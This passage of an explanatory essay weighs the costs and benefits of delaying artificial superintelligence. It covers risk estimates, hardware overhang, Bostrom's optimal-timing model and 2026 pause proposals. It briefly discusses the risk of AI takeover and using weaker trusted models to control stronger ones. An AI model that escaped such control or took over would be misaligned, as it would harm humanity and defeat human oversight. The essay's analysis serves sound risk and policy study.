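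The answer better supports the claim that ASI would greatly reduce the other risks than the claim that it would eliminate them, and the case for hurrying is weaker if any remain. If ASI removed only half of them, a year's delay would add half as much risk as it would if ASI removed them all, because humanity would face the other half whenever ASI arrived.

### Arrival in 2027, 2035 or 2045

Forethought compares dates much closer to current forecasts. In its three scenarios, AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It expects a lower risk of AI takeover in the later scenarios, because society would know more and put more resources into safety. Progress after automation would probably also be slower, leaving more time to use weaker, trusted models to control stronger ones. On the other hand, today's models may be unusually easy to align because they learn from human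 writing, and a later ASI is less likely to come from the same approach.

Humanity could avoid a takeover and still have a poor future, so Mia and Will, the note's two authors who made estimates, guessed the chance of a near-best future if no takeover happens. They multiplied four probabilities, each conditional on success in those above it. Each cell gives Mia's figure, then Will's.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
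|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Multiplier on the future's value | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

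Both rate 2035 highest. Mia values it 29% above 2027 and Will 54% above. The main problem with 2027 is that rapid progress could let a handful of people seize control. By 2045, the main problem is that China is more likely to lead, and both authors put the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if it gains a decisive advantage. (Mia's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which doesn't change the ranking.)

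Other catastrophes are the only disadvantage of delay in McAleese's comparison, but they make little difference here. Between the 2027 and 2045 scenarios, the chance of avoiding them falls by two percentage points for Mia and three for Will. That corresponds to an h of about 0.12% a year for Mia and 0.17% for Will, somewhat above Ord's figure but far below 1%.

The political harms of delay matter more. On McAleese's straight-line estimate, AI risk would be 45% in 2027, 37% in 2035 and 27% in 2045. Combining those figures with the multipliers puts the chance of a near-best future for those three years at 12%, 17% and 10% on Mia's estimates, and 2.4%, 4.3% and 3.1% on Will's. So a delay from 2027 to 2035 looks good on both sets of estimates, but a further ten years could do more harm through politics than good through alignment.

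Forethought has serious doubts about these numbers. It calls many of them "illegible guesses" and says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. The note also compares worlds where automation happens to come early or late. Progress would be slower in the later worlds partly because AI research had turned out to be harder, which a deliberate delay would not cause.

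### War and cooperation

Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war covers only its direct contribution to existential risk. Humanity would probably survive a war between great powers, but McAleese argues that such a war could destroy the cooperation that AI safety needs and push countries into developing technology recklessly. Severe climate change could do similar damage by increasing conflict over resources. In the survival formula, these effects raise R as well as h.

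The indirect effect could easily be larger than the direct one. As an illustration, if a great-power war had a 1% chance of starting each year and would raise AI risk by 20 percentage points, waiting a year would add about 0.2 points of risk through this route alone. That is a fifth of the reduction McAleese expects from the year's research, and far more than the 0.001% a year that Ord's estimate implies for nuclear war itself.

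Conditions for cooperation have worsened since Ord wrote his book. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he judges that nuclear risk has risen since Russia invaded Ukraine, and he expects warhead stockpiles to grow again. He thinks existential risk from climate change has fallen, because the worst emissions path now looks very unlikely and scientists have narrowed the range of warming they expect from a given amount of carbon. He also observes that Covid united people against a common threat for only a few months before the response became polarised.

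The risk of war isn't clearly a reason to build ASI sooner, though. McAleese suggests using peaceful periods for strategies that need a lot of cooperation, and an agreement to delay ASI is one of them. Rushing to build ASI could also provoke a conflict. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected powerful states to consider espionage, theft or even conquest to get hold of a foreign project close to success. McAleese thinks this danger begins once it is obvious that someone is about to create an ASI. Delaying ASI before that point also delays the danger, but a pause after it could prolong the standoff.

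## Hardware overhang and what follows for slowing AI down

Waiting could also make ASI itself more dangerous, because computers keep getting cheaper. McAleese expects that at first only a few companies or governments with very large budgets will be able to afford an ASI. If they hold back while hardware improves, more groups, including poorer ones, will be able to afford one. He calls this abundance of cheap, powerful hardware a hardware overhang.

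More competitors would probably make a race worse, and more of them would have to join any agreement to slow down. Small teams might have no money for safety staff and would be harder for inspectors to find than large labs. In the worst case, anyone could build an ASI on a personal computer, and humanity would face a high state risk for as long as that remained possible.

This weakens the assumption that AI risk falls as alignment research advances. Researchers might learn how to align an ASI during a long delay, but a careless group could still build the first one without using what they had learned. This effect takes time, though. If an ASI project costs $10 billion at first and the price halves every two years, it would cost about $7 billion after one year and about $310 million after ten. Better algorithms could bring the price down faster, but a delay of a few months would probably add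 few competitors.

### Hardware that piles up during a pause

Other writers use "overhang" for a sudden jump in capability after a pause. If governments stop developers from training larger models, chipmakers can keep making chips and researchers can keep improving algorithms. When the pause ends, developers can use the new chips and algorithms all at once. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts such a jump among the dangers of a pause, partly because society would have had no chance to adapt to the weaker systems in between. This problem differs from McAleese's because the jump could happen even if only three companies could afford the largest models.

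*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay written in August 2023, replies that the jump is a second-order effect of a pause, while the extra time is the first-order effect. Anyone who thinks a pause would do net harm should therefore show that the jump would do more harm than the extra time would do good. This requires showing both that most alignment progress comes from studying models close to superhuman level and that AI would rebound so fast that researchers ended up with less time to study them. The essay disputes the second claim. A pause would reduce demand for chips, and with it investment in factories, research and supporting software. Developers would need time to rebuild all of these, so they wouldn't quickly catch up with where they would have been without the pause.

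One commenter on the essay expected a much bigger jump. He calculated that after a three-year pause, the same money would buy 64 times as much computing power, better algorithms would multiply that by another 64, and larger budgets by 8, for a total increase of about 32,000 times. For the hardware figure, he assumed that Nvidia would release a new generation of graphics cards every year, each four times as powerful as the last. Nvidia has taken about two years per generation, which would reduce the 64 to 8. He argued more convincingly that a ban on only the largest training runs might do little to slow chipmaking, because people also buy these chips to play video games and run existing AI models.

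The evidence on spare hardware is indirect. In early 2023 the final training run for a leading language model cost about $40 million, which was so little for technology companies worth around $1 trillion that they could have trained much larger models by spending more. Since then, data centres' demand for electricity has grown enough to prompt efforts to restart closed nuclear plants. That suggests developers are short of computing power and have few idle chips. A pause could still create an overhang, because companies could later train new models on the chips that now serve their customers.

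### Options and their costs

One way to avoid McAleese's kind of overhang is for leading labs to buy hardware early, so that a large, visible and well-funded lab builds the first ASI as soon as anyone can. This could bring ASI forward and leave less time for alignment research, and McAleese thinks the net effect could easily be harmful. Slowing hardware progress avoids that problem because it postpones the date when even the richest lab could build an ASI. But chipmakers have strong incentives to keep improving their products. Another commenter on the 2023 essay suggested delaying new chip factories, since a five-year delay to a large factory is harder to make up than lost time in software.

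McAleese thinks limiting access to large amounts of hardware is more feasible. Cloud providers such as Amazon could refuse customers who don't show a strong commitment to AI safety, and he cites Amazon's 2021 decision to stop hosting the social network Parler. But refusing one customer is much easier than judging which AI developers deserve trust, and a cloud company that builds its own models would be judging its competitors. The policy wouldn't affect labs that own their data centres. It could also concentrate power in the few groups that kept their access, a danger that Forethought weights heavily in its estimates.

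Differential technological development, an idea Bostrom sets out in *Superintelligence*, applies to more than hardware. It means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Governments might slow advanced AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology together while funding AI safety and biosafety. ASI could then arrive later without humanity having to face the other dangerous technologies first. McAleese accepts that the necessary coordination may be hard to achieve.

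### Robustly positive actions

McAleese's estimates favour some delay, but slowing AI down isn't one of his main recommendations. He thinks the effects of timing are so complex that one missed consideration could make a seemingly helpful action harmful. He therefore recommends what Bostrom calls robustly positive actions, which are very likely to help in a wide range of scenarios. Speeding AI up doesn't qualify because it leaves less time for alignment research, and neither does slowing it down, which might create a hardware overhang or leave humanity exposed to other dangerous technologies.

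His list includes research on AI safety, other existential risks and strategy, as well as keeping the peace, limiting climate change and making decision-makers more aware of existential risk. Reducing the other risks would also let humanity delay ASI more safely if alignment turned out to need more time.

One weakness of the test is that the current pace of AI might fail it too. Companies and governments chose that pace, and it could also do net harm, so uncertainty about slowing down is not by itself a reason to keep it. Some items on the list may not be robust either. Bostrom warns that a push for a pause could draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify competition between countries. Telling decision-makers about the dangers of ASI could have the same effect.

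### Counting the lives of people alive today

In his 2026 paper, which counts only the lives of existing people, Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. The patient might die during surgery, but will probably die of the disease without it. Waiting might bring a more skilful surgeon, but the patient could die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

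In the basic model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, people have an average of 40 years left to live, so ordinary mortality, m₀, is 2.5% a year. After a successful launch, mortality falls to m₁, or 1 in 1,400 a year. If AI risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the wait that gives people the most expected years of life is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. With a starting risk of 50%, Bostrom gets these results:

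| Relative fall in AI risk each year | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

Slow progress makes waiting pointless, while very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary.

McAleese's figure of one percentage point a year is a 2% relative fall in risk at the start. Bostrom doesn't apply his formula to that figure, but it would give 0.93 in the brackets, which means launching at once is best. Launching at once is also best if the risk falls in a straight line, with about 700 expected years of life compared with 663 after a ten-year wait. A year's research raises the chance of a good launch by a fiftieth, from 50% to 51%, but about a fortieth of the population dies during that year.

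Someone who wants only to minimise existential risk would not count those ordinary deaths. On Ord's figures, each year of waiting would then add about 0.09% existential risk, and the same linear model favours a fifty-year delay. McAleese and Bostrom could therefore agree on every probability and still reach opposite conclusions.

Bostrom's answer also depends on how people value the future. If they value each year of life 3% less for every year they have to wait for it, the best delay using McAleese's 2% figure is about 22 years. If life after AGI would also be twice as good, launching immediately is best again.

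The moral standpoint of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* surprised some of Bostrom's readers, because *Superintelligence* had ended by calling the reduction of existential risk humanity's main moral priority, at least from an impersonal and secular perspective. Bostrom explained in the comments on the paper that he does not think only the interests of existing people matter. He considers them one part of a more plausible overall view, and thinks it is worth working out what they imply.

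The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this caveat lets Bostrom disown conclusions that policymakers may take literally. He points out that many people care about future generations, and he thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He is also appalled that the model can favour launching at once even with a 95% risk of catastrophe. The basic model favours this only if waiting wouldn't make AI any safer, but his objection about consent applies at any level of risk.

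Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint in the comments, arguing that Bostrom leaves out the patient's wishes about the surgery. Bostrom replied that the patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the trade-offs. That reply defends doing the calculation, but not limiting it to a narrow set of wishes.

### A short pause once AGI exists

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers could then test the actual system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. In one of the scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, AI risk falls at a relative rate of 70% a year for about the first four months, then 25% a year for a year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. Across his eight scenarios, the best pause ranges from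 3.6 months to 4.1 years.

He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the better course is to reach AGI sooner than expected, so that the fast safety research can begin, and then pause before full deployment. If developers can also run informative safety tests, they do better to base the launch date on the results than to fix it in advance.

In the 1.3-year example, the risk at launch would still be about 26%, so someone who wanted to minimise existential risk would keep waiting. With Bostrom's rates and Ord's estimate of the yearly risk from everything else, the survival formula gives a best pause of more than eighty years. If the other risks rose to 1% a year because AGI made the world more dangerous, the best pause would still be 6.3 years.

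At these rates, an overhang could outweigh the benefit of pausing too early. Suppose a three-year pause before AGI lowers AI risk by a relative 2% a year, or about 6% in total. If the jump after the pause took 18 days off the period when risk falls by 70% a year, it would cancel the whole gain. An early pause is therefore hard to justify if safety research speeds up that much at the end, unless developers can pause again once AGI exists.

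### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom worries that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Poorly designed rules could occupy safety staff with paperwork. Development might move to less careful companies or less cooperative countries, or into military projects if the rules exempted national security. Countries might cheat on an international agreement or accuse one another of cheating, which could lead to conflict.

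A long pause brings other dangers. Governments might build a powerful system of surveillance and control to enforce it, or make it permanent and lose the benefits of superintelligence. People could also still misuse existing AI systems during the pause.

How likely these failures are depends on who pauses. A leading company could use its lead for safety work without any new regulator, and its pause would end once a competitor caught up. But Bostrom estimates that any company's lead is now only a few months. A government could impose a longer pause, but with more risk of bureaucracy and militarisation. A global ban with effective verification would leave fewer places for development to continue, but would be the most likely to become permanent.

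### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In November, Amodei proposed a more specific plan in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He opposes a general pause but wants a law that requires risk assessments and outside testing and lets the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

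That wait resembles Bostrom's late pause, because researchers would already have the new model to study. Its value depends on how fast they could make progress. From a starting risk of 50%, a 90-day wait removes about 0.25 percentage points under McAleese's linear estimate, but about 13 points if risk falls by 70% a year, the relative rate Bostrom uses. McAleese guessed his rate, and Bostrom chose his to illustrate a burst of progress after AGI. Amodei's wait might come too early to benefit from that burst.

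Whether the 90-day wait is worthwhile can depend on the rate assumed for other risks. At Ord's rates, 90 days adds only about 0.02 percentage points of other risk, so the wait is worthwhile even if research goes at McAleese's slow pace. But in Gan's model, standing still with advanced AI carries a risk of almost 3% a year. At that rate, the wait slightly lowers humanity's chance of survival if research goes at McAleese's pace, but raises it from 50% to about 62% if research goes at Bostrom's. An overhang matters much less over such a short period. Even if the commenter's figure of 32,000-fold growth in three years were right, growth over 90 days would be only 2.4-fold.

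A wait this short may not be enough. Even at Bostrom's fast rate, it would leave a risk of about 37%, and Lifland wants a slowdown of many years. Amodei's plan might achieve more if each much stronger model triggered a new wait, since four waits would total eight months to a year. It would also help if regulators could extend a wait after bad test results, as in Bostrom's testing model.

An American law would not slow developers in other countries, and a lead of only a few months leaves little time for repeated waits. The July letter addresses this problem more directly, because governments would need ways to check each other's compliance before they could safely slow down together.

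Politics may be the more immediate obstacle. In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development but might not act quickly. By December 1, Amodei's proposals had met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition.

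In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that government is slow, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If AI can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, a law that takes two years to pass could pass after the period it is meant for. Companies could adopt the wait voluntarily before then, but any company that did so alone might lose most of its lead.
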